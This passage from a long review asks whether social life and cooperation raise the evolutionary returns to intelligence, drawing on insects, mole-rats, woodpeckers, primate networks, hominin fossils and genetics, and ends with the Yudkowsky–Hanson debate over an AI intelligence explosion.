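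Among social wasps, O'Donnell's team found no trend toward smaller mushroom bodies in species with larger colonies, as would be expected if the colony kept taking over work from the individual. Mushroom bodies seem to have shrunk when social life began and then stopped shrinking. Earlier work by Sarah Farris and Susanne Schulmeister also suggests that sociality doesn't explain the growth of these structures. They found that elaborate mushroom bodies evolved in ancestors whose young fed on other insects, which the mothers had to find.

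Not every insect fits this pattern. Pahlke and colleagues found in 2021 that the sweat bee *Augochlora pura*, which has lost its social behaviour, also has reduced mushroom bodies. Some social bees and wasps also have personal relationships within the colony. Individuals of one paper wasp species recognise one another by their faces, though their brains are smaller than a grain of rice.

African mole-rats allow a cleaner comparison. These burrowing rodents lead similar lives, but some species are solitary while others live in colonies where one female breeds and the rest help. In *Sociality does not drive the evolution of large brains*, Kverková, Bělíková and colleagues (2018) measured brain regions and estimated the number of neurons from a sample of cell nuclei. The solitary species tended to have larger brains and had more neurons in the forebrain.

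The less social mole-rats also had larger bodies, which may explain the whole difference in brain size. In ground squirrels, the social species have larger bodies and brains, but brain size relative to body size doesn't differ. The mole-rats show that a mammal can evolve one of the most cooperative societies known without adding neurons, but not that cooperation shrinks brains. Together, the two groups show that body size can create a correlation between sociality and brain size in either direction.

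Woodpeckers are a more direct challenge, partly because one of the researchers who studied them, Richard Byrne, co-edited *Machiavellian Intelligence*. In 2017, Natalia Fedorova, Cara Evans and Byrne compared brain size and social life across the woodpecker family. Most woodpeckers live alone or in pairs. In a few species, such as the acorn woodpecker, which stores thousands of acorns in holes drilled in trees, families stay together and defend their stores. After allowing for shared ancestry, the researchers found that species living in lasting groups had smaller brains. The length and strength of the pair bond made no difference to brain size.

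Dunbar and Shultz call it naive to count such results against the social brain hypothesis, since the hypothesis is about bonded relationships, not group size. This argument works well for comparisons between pairs and anonymous flocks, but less well here, because they list woodpeckers among the birds that probably have stable, bonded groups. They add that cooperative breeders with a single breeding pair may be different. Marmosets and tamarins, which breed this way, lack some of the brain regions that support bonding in other monkeys and apes.

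Fedorova, Evans and Byrne suggest that living in a group is mentally demanding only if its members also compete with one another. Where animals work together for a common benefit, a large brain may no longer be worth the energy it uses. McNally and colleagues' argument about relatedness leads to a similar conclusion, because close relatives can cooperate without keeping track of who has helped whom. Wasp and mole-rat colonies and woodpecker families consist largely of relatives.

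These cases contradict the claim that cooperation by itself raises the reward for intelligence. Cooperation could still raise it among animals that need each other but could also cheat or abandon each other, as human hunter-gatherers could. Rivalry would then account for part of the increase.

### What makes a society demanding

If group size is a poor measure, some feature of the pattern of relationships might be a better one. In *Cooperation and the social brain hypothesis in primate social networks*, MacLaren, Meng and colleagues (2024) asked whether primates with larger brains live in networks where cooperation can spread more easily.

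In one mathematical model, each animal in a network either always helps its neighbours or never does. Helping a neighbour lowers the helper's payoff by c and raises the neighbour's by b. When an animal dies, a copy of one of its neighbours takes its place, and neighbours with higher payoffs have a slightly better chance of being copied. Helpers therefore end up next to other helpers and benefit from their help. For any network, one can calculate how large the ratio b/c must be for natural selection to favour helping. In a large network where every animal has five neighbours, the threshold is about five. Having fewer neighbours lowers the threshold, because each helper's neighbours are then more likely to be helpers too.

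MacLaren and colleagues calculated the threshold for 53 networks from 17 species, nearly all based on who grooms whom. Species with larger brains had lower thresholds, after adjusting for the number of partners and how tightly they clustered. They estimate that a doubling of brain mass goes with a threshold about 30 per cent lower (95 per cent interval 3 to 49 per cent). Adding group size did not improve the predictions.

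The sample has only 17 species, seven of them macaques, and the researchers did not correct for shared ancestry. They also left out 13 networks in which the model favours spite (harming others at a disadvantage to oneself) instead of cooperation. Without the adjustment for partners and clustering, brain size predicts the threshold poorly in individual cases. The threshold is 11.4 for chimpanzees and only 2.2 for long-tailed macaques, whose brains are less than a fifth as heavy.

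The model's helpers also have no intelligence; they help every neighbour and remember nothing. When the threshold is low, cooperation can therefore spread without anyone judging a partner. A large brain might help an animal build such a network by choosing a few reliable companions. But once the network exists, cooperation within it needs less intelligence, at least of the kind used to detect cheats.

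*The meaning of social complexity* (Lein, Aprili and colleagues, 2025) proposes defining a society's complexity by its effect on fitness. By this definition, a society is more complex if an animal needs more brainpower to do equally well at some task that affects its offspring. Group size, pair bonds and alliances count only to the extent that they make such a task harder, so an insect colony may be elaborate as a society but still simple for the worker.

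Lein and colleagues simulated 200 species that differed only in their social lives, to find out whether researchers could recognise complexity from the outside. In each species, animals compete in pairs for food worth 1 point, and each chooses to fight or give way. If both give way, they share the food. If only one fights, it takes everything. If both fight, the stronger animal gets the food but loses 0.5 points, while the weaker loses 1.5. Animals don't know their own strength, but they can work it out by remembering whom they have beaten and who has beaten them. They lose 0.1 points for each additional memory.

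The species had groups of 10 to 100 animals, 4 to 64 opponents for each animal, and 100 to 500 contests in a lifetime. After 15,000 generations of selection, memory tended to be larger where any of these numbers was higher. But the pattern often vanished in part of the data:

- Among the 40 species with only 100 contests in a lifetime, group size had no effect on memory. Among those with 500 contests it had a clear effect, with a correlation of 0.59.
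- The number of opponents mattered when it rose from 4 to 16, but beyond 16 it made no detectable difference.
- In a selection of 28 species where animals with many opponents happened to have few contests, memory appeared to fall as the number of contests rose, the opposite of the true trend.

A biologist who studied only one of these subsets could reject the social brain hypothesis even if social life were the only cause of differences in memory. Contradictory results from real animals are therefore weaker evidence against the hypothesis than they seem. The hypothesis is also hard to refute, because a defender can always say that a study measured the wrong aspect of social life. Lein and colleagues recommend experiments that change an animal's social surroundings and measure which changes make its decisions worse.

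Their simulation also bears on runaway selection, though they did not set out to study it. Every animal's rivals could evolve better memories, yet each species evolved only a limited memory. Group size and the number of contests were fixed, so better memories could not make the society more demanding. The model also includes rivalry but no cooperation. Cooperation could keep raising the returns to intelligence only if it made the society more demanding as the animals became cleverer.

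### Why a correlation cannot show that returns rise

Suppose the evidence were much better than it is, and more social species always had larger brains. This still would not show that the returns to intelligence rise. In the earlier toy example, growth stops where the return, b(1 + mz), equals the cost, cz, which happens at

z = b/(c − bm).

In this example, more social species have a higher initial reward for intelligence, b, and c stays at 0.02. The table shows the level at which each species' intelligence stops increasing if cleverer companions lower the return to intelligence (m = −0.1), leave it unchanged (m = 0) or raise it (m = 0.1).

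| Species | b | Stops at, if returns fall | Stops at, if returns stay the same | Stops at, if returns rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least social | 0.06 | 2.3 | 3 | 4.3 |
| Intermediate | 0.10 | 3.3 | 5 | 10 |
| Most social | 0.14 | 4.1 | 7 | 23.3 |

The more social species is more intelligent in all three columns, including the one where returns fall. A correlation such as Dunbar's is therefore consistent with all of them, and can't by itself establish Agüera y Arcas's loop between troop size and brain size.

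The spacing differs between the columns. If returns rise, each step in b produces a larger jump in intelligence than the last. But testing for this pattern requires knowing b for each species, and group size doesn't measure it. If b rose steeply with group size, the same widening gaps would appear without any feedback.

Living species also show us brain sizes at which evolution has stopped or slowed. At such a size, the return from a further increase is balanced by its disadvantages, in macaques as well as mice. The return may have risen or fallen as the brain evolved to that size, and we can't tell which from the final size.

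An experiment could separate these possibilities by varying an individual's intelligence and its companions' intelligence independently. Suppose an animal of ordinary intelligence raises 2.0 young among ordinary companions, and a slightly cleverer one raises 2.2. Among clever companions, the ordinary animal raises 2.5. If the cleverer one raises 2.7, clever companions have helped both animals equally, and the return to intelligence is still 0.2. If it raises 3.0, the return has risen to 0.5. A study that compared only clever groups with ordinary groups would find more young in the clever groups in both cases.

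Field biologists could look for the same difference in magpies by checking whether test performance affects breeding success more in groups of good performers. They would need many groups and a way to separate inherited ability from the effects of a good upbringing. Researchers could run a controlled experiment with the guppies that Kotrschal's team bred for large and small brains, placing fish from each line among companions from either line and counting their surviving young. The count would reflect the drawbacks of a larger brain if the fish had to find their own food and avoid predators.

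A third line of guppies with still larger brains could show whether the return keeps rising or begins to level off. But guppies may be too simple to settle this, because they don't plan hunts together or build up techniques over generations. In animals that do, generations last for decades, and no one can breed them for brain size. The remaining evidence for the human lineage is in fossils and stone tools.

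## What the human fossil record shows

If hominin brains grew because each gain in intelligence raised the reward for the next, growth should have sped up as brains got larger. If selection was equally strong throughout, brains would have grown at a steady pace. Changes of climate, or the arrival of new species, would have made them grow in steps. If brains grew to solve a fixed problem, such as finding food in drier country, they should have stopped growing once they were good enough to solve it.

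These patterns can look alike in fossils. In Gavrilets and Vose's simulated runaway, a long wait comes before the explosion and a plateau after it, so fossils from such a population would look like a single step. Steady percentage growth can also look like acceleration. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) fits a long-term line to 233 fossils, and the line rises by about 52 per cent every million years. On that line, brain volume goes from about 405 cubic centimetres three million years ago to 615 two million years ago, 930 one million years ago and 1,410 today. Each million years adds more than the last (210, 315 and 480 cubic centimetres), although the percentage stays the same. Percentage growth is the fairer measure because differences between individuals also increase with brain size, and selection can work only on such differences.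 Most studies therefore use the logarithm of volume, which turns steady percentage growth into a straight line.

### Gradual growth, bursts or acceleration

Du, Zipkin and colleagues, in *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent*, studied brain size in hominins from 3.2 to 0.5 million years ago. Their sample was 94 fossils, according to Lab Manager's *Brain Size of Human Ancestors Evolved Gradually Over 3 Million Years*. The team compared six patterns of change, including random drift, no net change and a sudden jump from one stable level to another. Gradual growth fitted the hominins as a whole far better than the others.

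Average hominin brain size can rise because a lineage evolves larger brains, a large-brained species appears, or a small-brained one dies out. Only the first could result from companions making one another's intelligence more valuable, because that feedback works within a breeding population. The disappearance of the small-brained *Paranthropus* from eastern Africa about 1.4 million years ago raised the hominin average without any lineage having to evolve a larger brain. Du's team found that growth within lineages accounted for 88 per cent of the increase when they sorted the fossils into few species, and 64 per cent when they sorted them into many.

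Du and colleagues also asked whether steady selection could explain this growth. They calculated that brains should grow by about 20 per cent every 300,000 years, using a typical strength of selection from studies of other traits and an estimate of the heritable variation in human brain size. At that pace, brains would have grown more than fivefold between 3.2 and 0.5 million years ago, but they grew a little less than threefold. Growth within lineages was slower than predicted in every interval except one, from 1.7 to 1.4 million years ago. Du and colleagues infer that selection for larger brains came in episodes too brief for the fossils to show separately, with standstill or random drift between them.

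This fits poorly with a single long runaway. The explosive phase in Gavrilets and Vose's simulation lasts 5,000 to 10,000 generations, whereas hominin brains grew over about 75,000. A series of short runaways, each ending in a plateau, would fit better, but so would a series of changes in climate or diet.

In *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (2019), Miller, Barton and Nunn tested directly for acceleration, which none of the six patterns had included. They first estimated the brain size expected of an ordinary primate with the same body weight and ancestry as each of nine hominins. The brain of *Australopithecus afarensis* was 59 per cent larger than expected, that of *Homo erectus* 121 per cent, that of Neanderthals 201 per cent and that of *Homo sapiens* 238 per cent. They then compared four accounts of how this excess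 had evolved. The best-supported account combined a trend towards larger brains with an increasing rate of change, and its statistical support relative to a steady trend was about 18 to 1.

But the evidence favors an accelerating trend over a rising rate of change with no trend by only about 2 to 1. The analysis uses one average for each of nine hominins, so it has little data and can't detect growth within a species. Miller and his colleagues say the acceleration is consistent with feedback between brain size and culture or language, or with an arms race between members of a species.

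Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) conducted the largest study of brain size increase within species, *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*. They collected brain volumes for 285 fossil hominins up to seven million years old. To separate increases within species from differences between species, they split each fossil's age into the average age for its species and the fossil's difference from that average. Because experts disagree about dates, body weights, family trees and which species some fossils belong to, they repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different choices.

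Within species, later individuals had larger brains, but after allowing for body weight, Püschel and colleagues found no separate trend over time between species. Brain size also increased faster within later species, and fastest in Neanderthals. The researchers, who include Barton, again see this as a possible sign of positive feedback. They had no body weights for 184 of the 285 fossils, so they drew values at random from the range for the species. Filling the gaps another way gave the same result.

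Two other studies found no such acceleration. Gingerich grouped his 233 fossils into intervals of 100,000 years and tested every stretch of the series against random change. Brain size was stable from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, rose until 1.5 million years ago, was stable again until 0.7 million years ago, and then rose until about 10,000 years ago. The boundaries between these phases are uncertain by several hundred thousand years. He also estimated that average brain size changed by about 0.15 standard deviations per generation, similar to traits in living populations. Almost all of these changes cancelled out, so the net change over the whole period was only about 0.0001 standard deviations per generation.

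*When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?* (DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues, 2021) used 985 skulls of hominins and fossil apes to look for changes in the rate at which brain size evolved. Brains grew by about 7 per cent per million years until 2.1 million years ago. The rate then rose to one that would more than double brain size in a million years, before falling to about 55 per cent per million years around 1.5 million years ago.

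| Study | Material | Pattern of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 94 fossils | Gradual, mostly within lineages |
| Miller and colleagues | Averages for nine hominins | Accelerating, relative to body weight |
| Püschel and colleagues | 285 fossils | Within species, faster in later species |
| Gingerich | 233 fossils | Two bursts and two standstills |
| DeSilva and colleagues | 985 skulls | Fastest from 2.1 to 1.5 million years ago, then slower |

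The results conflict less than they seem to. A single trend line fitted to all the fossils mixes lineages that lived at the same time, so it can flatten while brain size grows faster within some of them. A series of bursts also looks like gradual growth if the fossils are grouped into long enough periods. But the case for acceleration depends on how researchers sort the fossils and adjust for body weight, and runaway growth ought to be visible without relying so heavily on those choices.

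The palaeoanthropologist Ian Tattersall doubts that most of the growth in brain size took place within species. In *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, he argues that researchers have put too many different fossils into too few species, and that most increases coincided with the arrival of a new species. African fossils from about 2 million to 900,000 years ago show no consistent growth. Then *Homo heidelbergensis*, with a mean brain volume of 1,227 millilitres, appeared about 600,000 years ago. His main exception is Asian *Homo erectus*, whose brains grew from 917 millilitres at the early site of Sangiran in Java to 1,148 at the much later site of Ngandong. Tattersall thinks that such irregular growth counts against a social cause, which he says should have produced a smooth rise. But a social cause need not produce a smooth rise, since rivalry alone produced a sudden burst in Gavrilets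 and Vose's model.

Whatever its exact shape, the trend lasted unusually long. Ben‐Dor and Barkai cite a survey of 251 series of fossil measurements, in which sustained change in one direction best described only 5 per cent of the series, or 13 per cent by a more sensitive method. They argue that an explanation must account for this long duration, but the growing problem that drove the trend could as easily be the disappearance of large prey as the cleverness of companions.

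### Small brains that lasted, and the large brains of Neanderthals

Some late hominins had small brains. *Homo naledi* lived in southern Africa about 300,000 years ago with a brain of 465 to 560 millilitres, when other African hominins had brains more than twice as large. *Homo floresiensis*, a small toolmaker from Flores, lived even later. Gingerich treats both as outliers from the broad lineage that led to modern people, and Miller's nine hominins include neither.

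If living in groups and making tools were enough to start runaway growth in brain size, these species should have had large brains too. Tattersall thinks their lineages most probably never had large ones. Others think that the ancestors of *Homo floresiensis* shrank on an island with little food. If so, selection began to favour smaller brains, and any feedback was too weak to prevent it. Nobody knows how either species organised its social life, so they may have lacked the kind of cooperation that makes intelligence valuable. But they do show that a hominin could survive for a very long time without following the trend towards larger brains.

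Neanderthals present the opposite difficulty because they had large brains, but genetic evidence suggests that they lived in small, scattered groups. The 25 skulls in Tattersall's table average 1,415 millilitres, and ten late ones average 1,567, more than the 1,499 of *Homo sapiens* from the same era. Flinn and colleagues' version of the arms race predicts that selection for intelligence is strongest where people are numerous, and Dunbar's equation links large brains to large groups. In 2013 Eiluned Pearce, Chris Stringer and Dunbar proposed that Neanderthals, who had larger eyes and heavier bodies, may have used more of their brains for sight and movement. If they are right, estimates of the tissue left for social life based on brain volume, the only measure available for most fossils, can be wrong by hundreds of millilitres.

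### Why faster growth does not mean rising returns

Even if no one disputed that human brain evolution accelerated, that would not settle whether returns to intelligence increase without limit. How fast a trait evolves depends on its heritable variation, its benefits and its drawbacks, and fossils show only the combined effect of all three.

Suppose a slightly larger brain adds 0.10 expected offspring and takes away 0.08, for a gradient of 0.02. If cooking or help with children halves the loss to 0.04, the gradient rises to 0.06 and brains grow three times as fast, though the return is still 0.10. They would grow just as fast if the return had fallen to 0.09 and the loss to 0.03. The standstill in brain size between 1.5 and 0.7 million years ago is equally ambiguous. Returns may have stopped rising, or they may have risen while larger heads made birth more dangerous.

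To separate the two, researchers would need to know how much the demands of a larger brain reduced hominins' number of offspring at each date. Teeth, pelvises and the remains of meals give some idea of those demands, but not of how many offspring were lost to them. Researchers can instead build a model that includes the energy a brain uses and see which way of life produces a human-sized brain.

### An energy budget for the human brain

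González-Forero and Gardner did this in 2018 with the model in which working with a partner led to smaller brains. The model follows a female from birth and divides her body into brain, reproductive tissue and everything else. Each tissue needs energy for growth and maintenance, in amounts the researchers took mainly from measurements of living people. Some of the brain's energy goes into learning and remembering skills, which she uses to get more energy. The share of her energy that each tissue gets at each age evolves.

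She gets her energy by meeting four kinds of challenge. The researchers tried the full range of mixtures of the four and compared the resulting adult brain and body weights with those of real hominins. The last column shows the mixture that best matched *Homo sapiens*.

| Challenge | Whose skills count | Effect of more such challenges on brain size | Share in the best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecological | Her own, against nature | Larger | 60% |
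| Cooperative | Hers and a partner's, against nature | Smaller | 30% |
| Between groups | Hers and a partner's, against another pair's | Usually smaller | 10% |
| Between individuals | Her own, against a rival's | Larger or smaller | 0% |

With this mixture, the model gives an adult brain of about 1.28 kilograms, close to the real average for women. It also gives a long childhood, an adolescence and an adulthood at roughly the right ages.

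Cooperative challenges make brains smaller in this model. A species that faced only ecological challenges would evolve a brain larger than ours, and the cooperative share brings it down to the observed size. The percentages therefore don't mean that ecology caused 60 per cent of the human brain's growth and cooperation 30 per cent. The match for Neanderthals has 80 per cent ecological challenges and 20 per cent cooperative ones, which is why their brains come out larger.

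Rivalry between individuals failed for a different reason. It could increase brain size, but large-brained rivals made food so hard to get that bodies shrank, leaving a brain too large for a human-sized body. An arms race can therefore make intelligence more necessary while taking away the energy needed to support it.

In the model, the mixture of challenges produced brains and bodies of human size only when the benefit of learning tailed off slowly. Skill raises how efficiently an individual obtains energy, up to a maximum. If a child can learn ten skills and the first three bring her to 80 per cent of the maximum, the other seven can add only 20 per cent between them, and a large brain to hold them is a waste. If the first three bring her to only 40 per cent, the rest are still well worth learning. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture may have made the benefit tail off more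 slowly by giving young people useful things to learn for longer.

Returns to skill diminish in both versions of the paper's model, so the more an individual already knows, the less she gains from learning something new. A brain three times the size of an ape's can still evolve under these conditions, so the size of the human brain is no evidence that returns to intelligence rose.

The case against social causes is weaker than the percentages make it look. Because the four shares have to add up to 100, only three can vary freely. The researchers chose them to match just two numbers, adult brain weight and adult body weight, so a close match was likely. The ages of childhood and adolescence are a better test, though the researchers had also adjusted five other quantities by hand to fit the way people grow.

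Social life enters the model only as a way of getting food. The model leaves out competition between males for mates, which was the only reward for intelligence in Gavrilets and Vose's simulation, so the finding about rivalry applies only to contests over energy. Digging up roots alone also counts as an ecological challenge, even if a woman learned the method from her grandmother. If culture kept learning worthwhile, the model is compatible with a social explanation, but one closer to the cultural brain hypothesis than to the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis. González-Forero and Gardner call their analysis "an illustrative starting point".

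### A by-product of selection on fertility

The 2018 model calculated only the endpoint of evolution. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, extended it to follow the whole path, starting from a brain the size of *Australopithecus*'s. In the extended model, the brain tripled in size without any direct selection for a larger brain.

In this version, everyone has the same chance of surviving each year, and the number of offspring depends only on the number of mature ovarian follicles, which release eggs. Brain size does not directly affect how many offspring a female has. But the genes that govern growth affect both the brain and the ovaries. In a demanding environment where people can keep learning, the genes that lead to many follicles late in life also lead to a large brain, so selection for more follicles also makes brains larger.

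The result is surprising partly because of how the model separates development from selection. A larger brain holds more skill, skill brings in energy, and energy builds reproductive tissue. In the model, this chain counts as development, and only its last link counts as selection. But if we consider the total effect of a slightly larger brain on an individual's number of offspring, the energy it brings in is a return to brain size. The model is still a useful warning that a trait can change greatly without itself being the target of selection.

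*Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) gives the fullest account of the model's failures. The modelled path of brain size for *Homo sapiens* fits the fossils fairly well. For *Homo heidelbergensis* and Neanderthals, brains reach full size within about 1.1 million years of starting from *Homo habilis*, much earlier than in the fossil record. The path for *Homo habilis* swings between 400 grams and almost 1,000 before it settles. In children, the model produces spurts of brain growth that nobody has seen in averages for real children. It also implies that early hominins got most of their food cooperatively and later ones mostly alone, which is nearly the reverse of the usual view.

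Measurements alone determine 12 of the model's 26 parameters. The two researchers have so far compared only one version with the evidence, and they propose testing many models against the same fossils to see which explains them best. Until someone tests a model in which clever companions raise the reward for cleverness, the success of the ecological version can't rule out that idea.

### Did the human brain shrink?

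The trend seems to have reversed in the recent past. In Tattersall's table, 29 *Homo sapiens* skulls from the last ice age average 1,499 millilitres and more than 500 recent ones average 1,330, a fall of about 11 per cent. Individual brains typically differ from the average by about 10 per cent, so the average of 29 skulls should lie within about 55 millilitres of the true average, and chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 169. A sample biased towards men might explain it, since men have larger brains on average and their heavier skulls may survive more often.

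DeSilva and colleagues estimate that the decline in brain size began only 3,000 years ago, give or take about 2,000 years. Earlier estimates ranged from 35,000 to 10,000 years ago. The new date would rule out several explanations. People's bodies began to get smaller about 50,000 years ago, which is too early, and the loss of 5 kilograms would account for only 22 millilitres of brain. Farming also began too early, at least in the places where it first arose. The team proposes that people came to store knowledge outside their own heads and to make decisions in groups, so each person needed less brain.

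They support this with evidence from ants, which also farm, divide labour and solve problems collectively. In one group of fungus-growing ants, species with larger colonies have smaller brains. But they also report that in other ants a larger colony goes with a larger brain, so the comparison shows only that a decline in brain size is possible. Selection also acts differently on ants than on people, because most worker ants leave no offspring. A worker whose brain uses little energy can spread its genes by making the colony more efficient. A person who relies on other people's knowledge still has to have children to pass on that tendency.

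DeSilva's team calculated that the brain shrank 50 times faster than it had grown. Gingerich's work shows that such comparisons are unfair, because almost any trait changes faster when measured over a few thousand years than over a million, as increases and decreases mostly cancel out over the longer period. A fall of 11 per cent in 3,000 years is about 0.01 standard deviations per generation, which is well within the rates at which living populations can change.

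In 2022 Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski disputed that brain size had declined. They pointed out that more than half of the skulls came from about the last hundred years, and only 23 from the period that mattered most for dating the change. Those 23 came from places as far apart as England, China and Mali, where farming and complex societies arose at different times. When Villmoare and Grabowski reanalysed the data with samples they considered better suited to the question, they found no reduction in any period since *Homo sapiens* appeared, about 300,000 years ago.

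DeSilva and his colleagues replied in 2023 that their critics had used only portions of the dataset, and that anthropologists had documented the decline many times with independent collections. They stood by a recent date, between 5,000 and 3,000 years ago, but invited more work on the timing and the cause. The independent collections are good evidence that some decline took place, but much weaker evidence for the date, because a line fitted to a few old skulls and hundreds of modern ones can bend almost anywhere in the gap between them. If the date is wrong, the explanations it ruled out become possible again.

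None of these outcomes fits the idea that brains grow for as long as cooperation does. Over the last 10,000 years, people have lived in larger groups, divided their work more finely and accumulated more knowledge than ever before. If brains shrank because others supplied the knowledge, then cooperation reduced the benefits of individual brain tissue until its drawbacks outweighed them. If brains stayed the same size, the benefits of more tissue no longer outweighed the drawbacks, despite 300,000 years of growing culture. A decline due to poor food or smaller bodies would provide little evidence about those benefits.

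A defender of rising returns to intelligence can answer that intelligence kept increasing without more brain tissue. Tattersall has a similar view. He thinks symbolic thought, which he connects with language, produced better results from less brain and made the extra volume a burden. Returns to intelligence could then still have risen, but we would not be able to test this with skulls.

### Genes and recent selection

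DNA might provide evidence of selection for mental abilities that skulls can't. Geneticists have found thousands of variants that are slightly more common in people who stay longer at school or do better on intelligence tests. Each variant has a tiny effect, and researchers add these effects up into a polygenic score. If selection has favoured the abilities associated with a higher score, the variants should have become more common over time than migration and chance alone would make them.

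In a study first posted in 2024, Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues compared DNA from 8,433 people who lived in western Eurasia during the past 14,000 years with DNA from 6,510 people living today. They looked for variants that had become steadily more or less common, and found strong evidence of selection at 347 places in the genome. They also found that combinations of variants now associated with higher test scores, higher household income and more schooling had become more common. If they are right, selection favoured something connected with cognitive performance during the same millennia when brains may have shrunk.

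Akbari and his colleagues warn that the traits were measured in modern industrial societies and that nobody knows which ones helped people in the past. A variant that makes people more likely to stay in school today may have helped villagers who had no schools by making them more patient, healthier or later to have children.

The scores may also be misleading. If two groups of people differ in both ancestry and upbringing, a variant that is common in the better-educated group can look as if it improved education. These small errors add up over thousands of variants. In 2019, for example, teams led by Jeremy Berg and Mashaal Sohail found that much of the evidence for selection on height in Europe weakened or vanished when they calculated the variants' effects from a more uniform sample. Schooling is more exposed to the problem because it depends so much on family and class. When Laurence Howe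 and colleagues compared siblings, who share both, the estimated effects of variants on schooling shrank by roughly half.

Selection in recent generations is easier to observe, since researchers can count children. In 2017 Augustine Kong and colleagues reported on more than 100,000 Icelanders. Those with higher genetic scores for education had fewer children, and had them later, even when compared with people who had the same amount of schooling. Between people born in 1910 and those born in 1990, the average score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade. The effect is small, and it reveals little about earlier societies, because contraception and long education have greatly changed the link between success and family size. But it shows that a society can reward an ability with money and status while people who have more of it leave fewer descendants.

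Even perfect scores would measure only the average selection gradient over some period, not the return to intelligence by itself. Researchers could check whether selection grew stronger as the average score rose, but farming, cities and epidemics arrived during the same 14,000 years, and any of them could have changed that return. Comparing populations with different average scores would not help either, because scores calculated from one population predict poorly in others, and a difference between their averages does not reliably indicate a difference in ability.

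## How the argument is used about artificial intelligence

People who argue about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) often cite human evolution as a precedent but draw opposite conclusions from it. Some think the growth of the hominin brain suggests that a machine able to improve itself would soon far surpass people. Others think intelligence has always advanced by combining many minds, so no single machine will do this.

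The first view goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at intellectual work could also design better machines than people can, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky treated this as a question about returns, asking how much more intelligence an AI gains when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. He compared this to a pile of uranium in which each splitting atom causes, on average, k others to split. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. In the first reactor, in 1942, k was only 1.0006, yet the reaction doubled every two minutes.

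### Brain growth as evidence about returns

Yudkowsky looked to hominins for evidence that improving a mind does not quickly become harder. An animal can use energy for its brain or for other things, such as its immune system. Selection should shift energy between these uses until an extra unit would add the same number of offspring in either. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19 per cent of the body's energy instead of 20. If further thinking were of little use, selection would shrink the brain, and the saved energy would go elsewhere. But hominin brains grew, so he concluded that better brain design had raised the marginal fitness return on brain tissue, much as more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on lighting.

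He thought that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in how the brain works, and he did not treat brain growth as a measure of how intelligence increases with size. He distinguished how much better a larger brain thinks from how many more offspring better thinking brings. The second effect can be weak. For example, the mathematician John von Neumann, whom many colleagues considered the cleverest person they had met, had one child.

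Even the conclusion that the return rose assumes that the burden of supporting each gram of brain did not fall, and for hominins it probably did. Suppose the return from one more gram halves whenever the brain doubles in size, while the burden of each gram is the same at any size. A new design that makes every gram four times as useful then leads to a brain four times as large. So does help with food and children that cuts the burden of each gram to a quarter, with no change in design. Returns diminish with size in both cases.

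Yudkowsky also argued from the pace of evolution. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through a population of N individuals, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has a 6 per cent chance of spreading and needs about 875 generations. With a 0.3 per cent advantage, the chance is 0.6 per cent and the time about 8,750 generations, or 175,000 years. If each improvement in the brain had raised fitness much less than the one before, evolution would soon have slowed greatly, and he saw no sign of that in the fossils.

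This is a good argument that fitness returns did not collapse while brains were growing, but a weaker one about intelligence itself, for a reason he gives. If everyone wants to mate with whoever seems cleverest, a tiny lead in intelligence can bring many extra offspring. He mentions only sexual selection, but the same applies to any contest in which success depends on being ahead of one's companions. A machine used to predict a protein's shape gains no such advantage from being slightly more intelligent than another machine. The more the human brain grew because of social rivalry, the less its growth can show about how much extra intelligence helps in solving problems in nature.

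In a footnote, Yudkowsky accepts that returns may have levelled off recently. He doubts that the birth canal alone has kept brains from growing, because Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern people, and some people today have unusually large heads and their mothers survived the birth. He concludes that there has been no strong selection for larger brains in the recent past. This need not mean that people became less intelligent, since a more efficient brain can do the same work with less tissue, but it does mean that either better thinking came to add fewer offspring than before or extra brain tissue came to improve thinking less.

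His forecast also depends on the claim that an AI improving itself would do so faster as it became more capable, whereas natural selection improved hominin brains from outside, at a pace that did not depend on how clever the hominins were. He therefore expects such a system either to get stuck early or to improve very quickly, and thinks outcomes in between are unlikely.

### Hanson's case for culture and the economy

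The economist Robin Hanson disputed this forecast with Yudkowsky on a shared blog in 2008 and in person in 2011. Their exchanges appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). They disagreed most about whether one AI project could go from almost no power to overwhelming power without warning. According to a summary in the book, Hanson thought the probability of this was below 1 per cent and Yudkowsky thought it was above 10 per cent.

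Hanson thought that humans overtook chimpanzees because they accumulated knowledge through culture. Language made knowledge easier to pass on accurately, and free hands and wide travel gave people more use for it. He argued that culture brings little benefit until there is enough of it to sustain itself, after which it grows. A species just past that threshold could leave its relatives far behind without a much better-designed brain.

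He compared the arrival of humans with that of farming and industry, the other two times growth sped up suddenly and permanently. He attributed all three mainly to better ways of spreading innovations, and noted that the gains were shared more widely each time. He therefore expected AI to advance through many small innovations across the whole economy.

Yudkowsky took seriously the possibility that humans succeeded by crossing a threshold. Going from sharing no knowledge to sharing a little might matter far more than any later improvement, in which case more intelligence would not repeat the gain. But he also thought that people might be barely past the threshold, since they have to teach each other slowly, in words, whereas an AI could copy a complete skill.

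Yudkowsky also complained that Hanson's economic model of a world with machine workers left out the gains from larger, faster or better-designed minds. Hanson responded to a draft of the 2013 report by saying that leaving a factor out of a model does not mean considering it negligible. Yudkowsky agreed, but said the omission would still make Hanson's growth estimates too low.

Brain growth is consistent with both views. According to the cultural brain hypothesis, brains grew because there was more and more to learn, so culture could have been the main human advantage even while brains tripled in size. In that model, knowledge also keeps increasing after brains reach their limit, which fits Hanson's emphasis on the last ten thousand years.

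### Societies of agents

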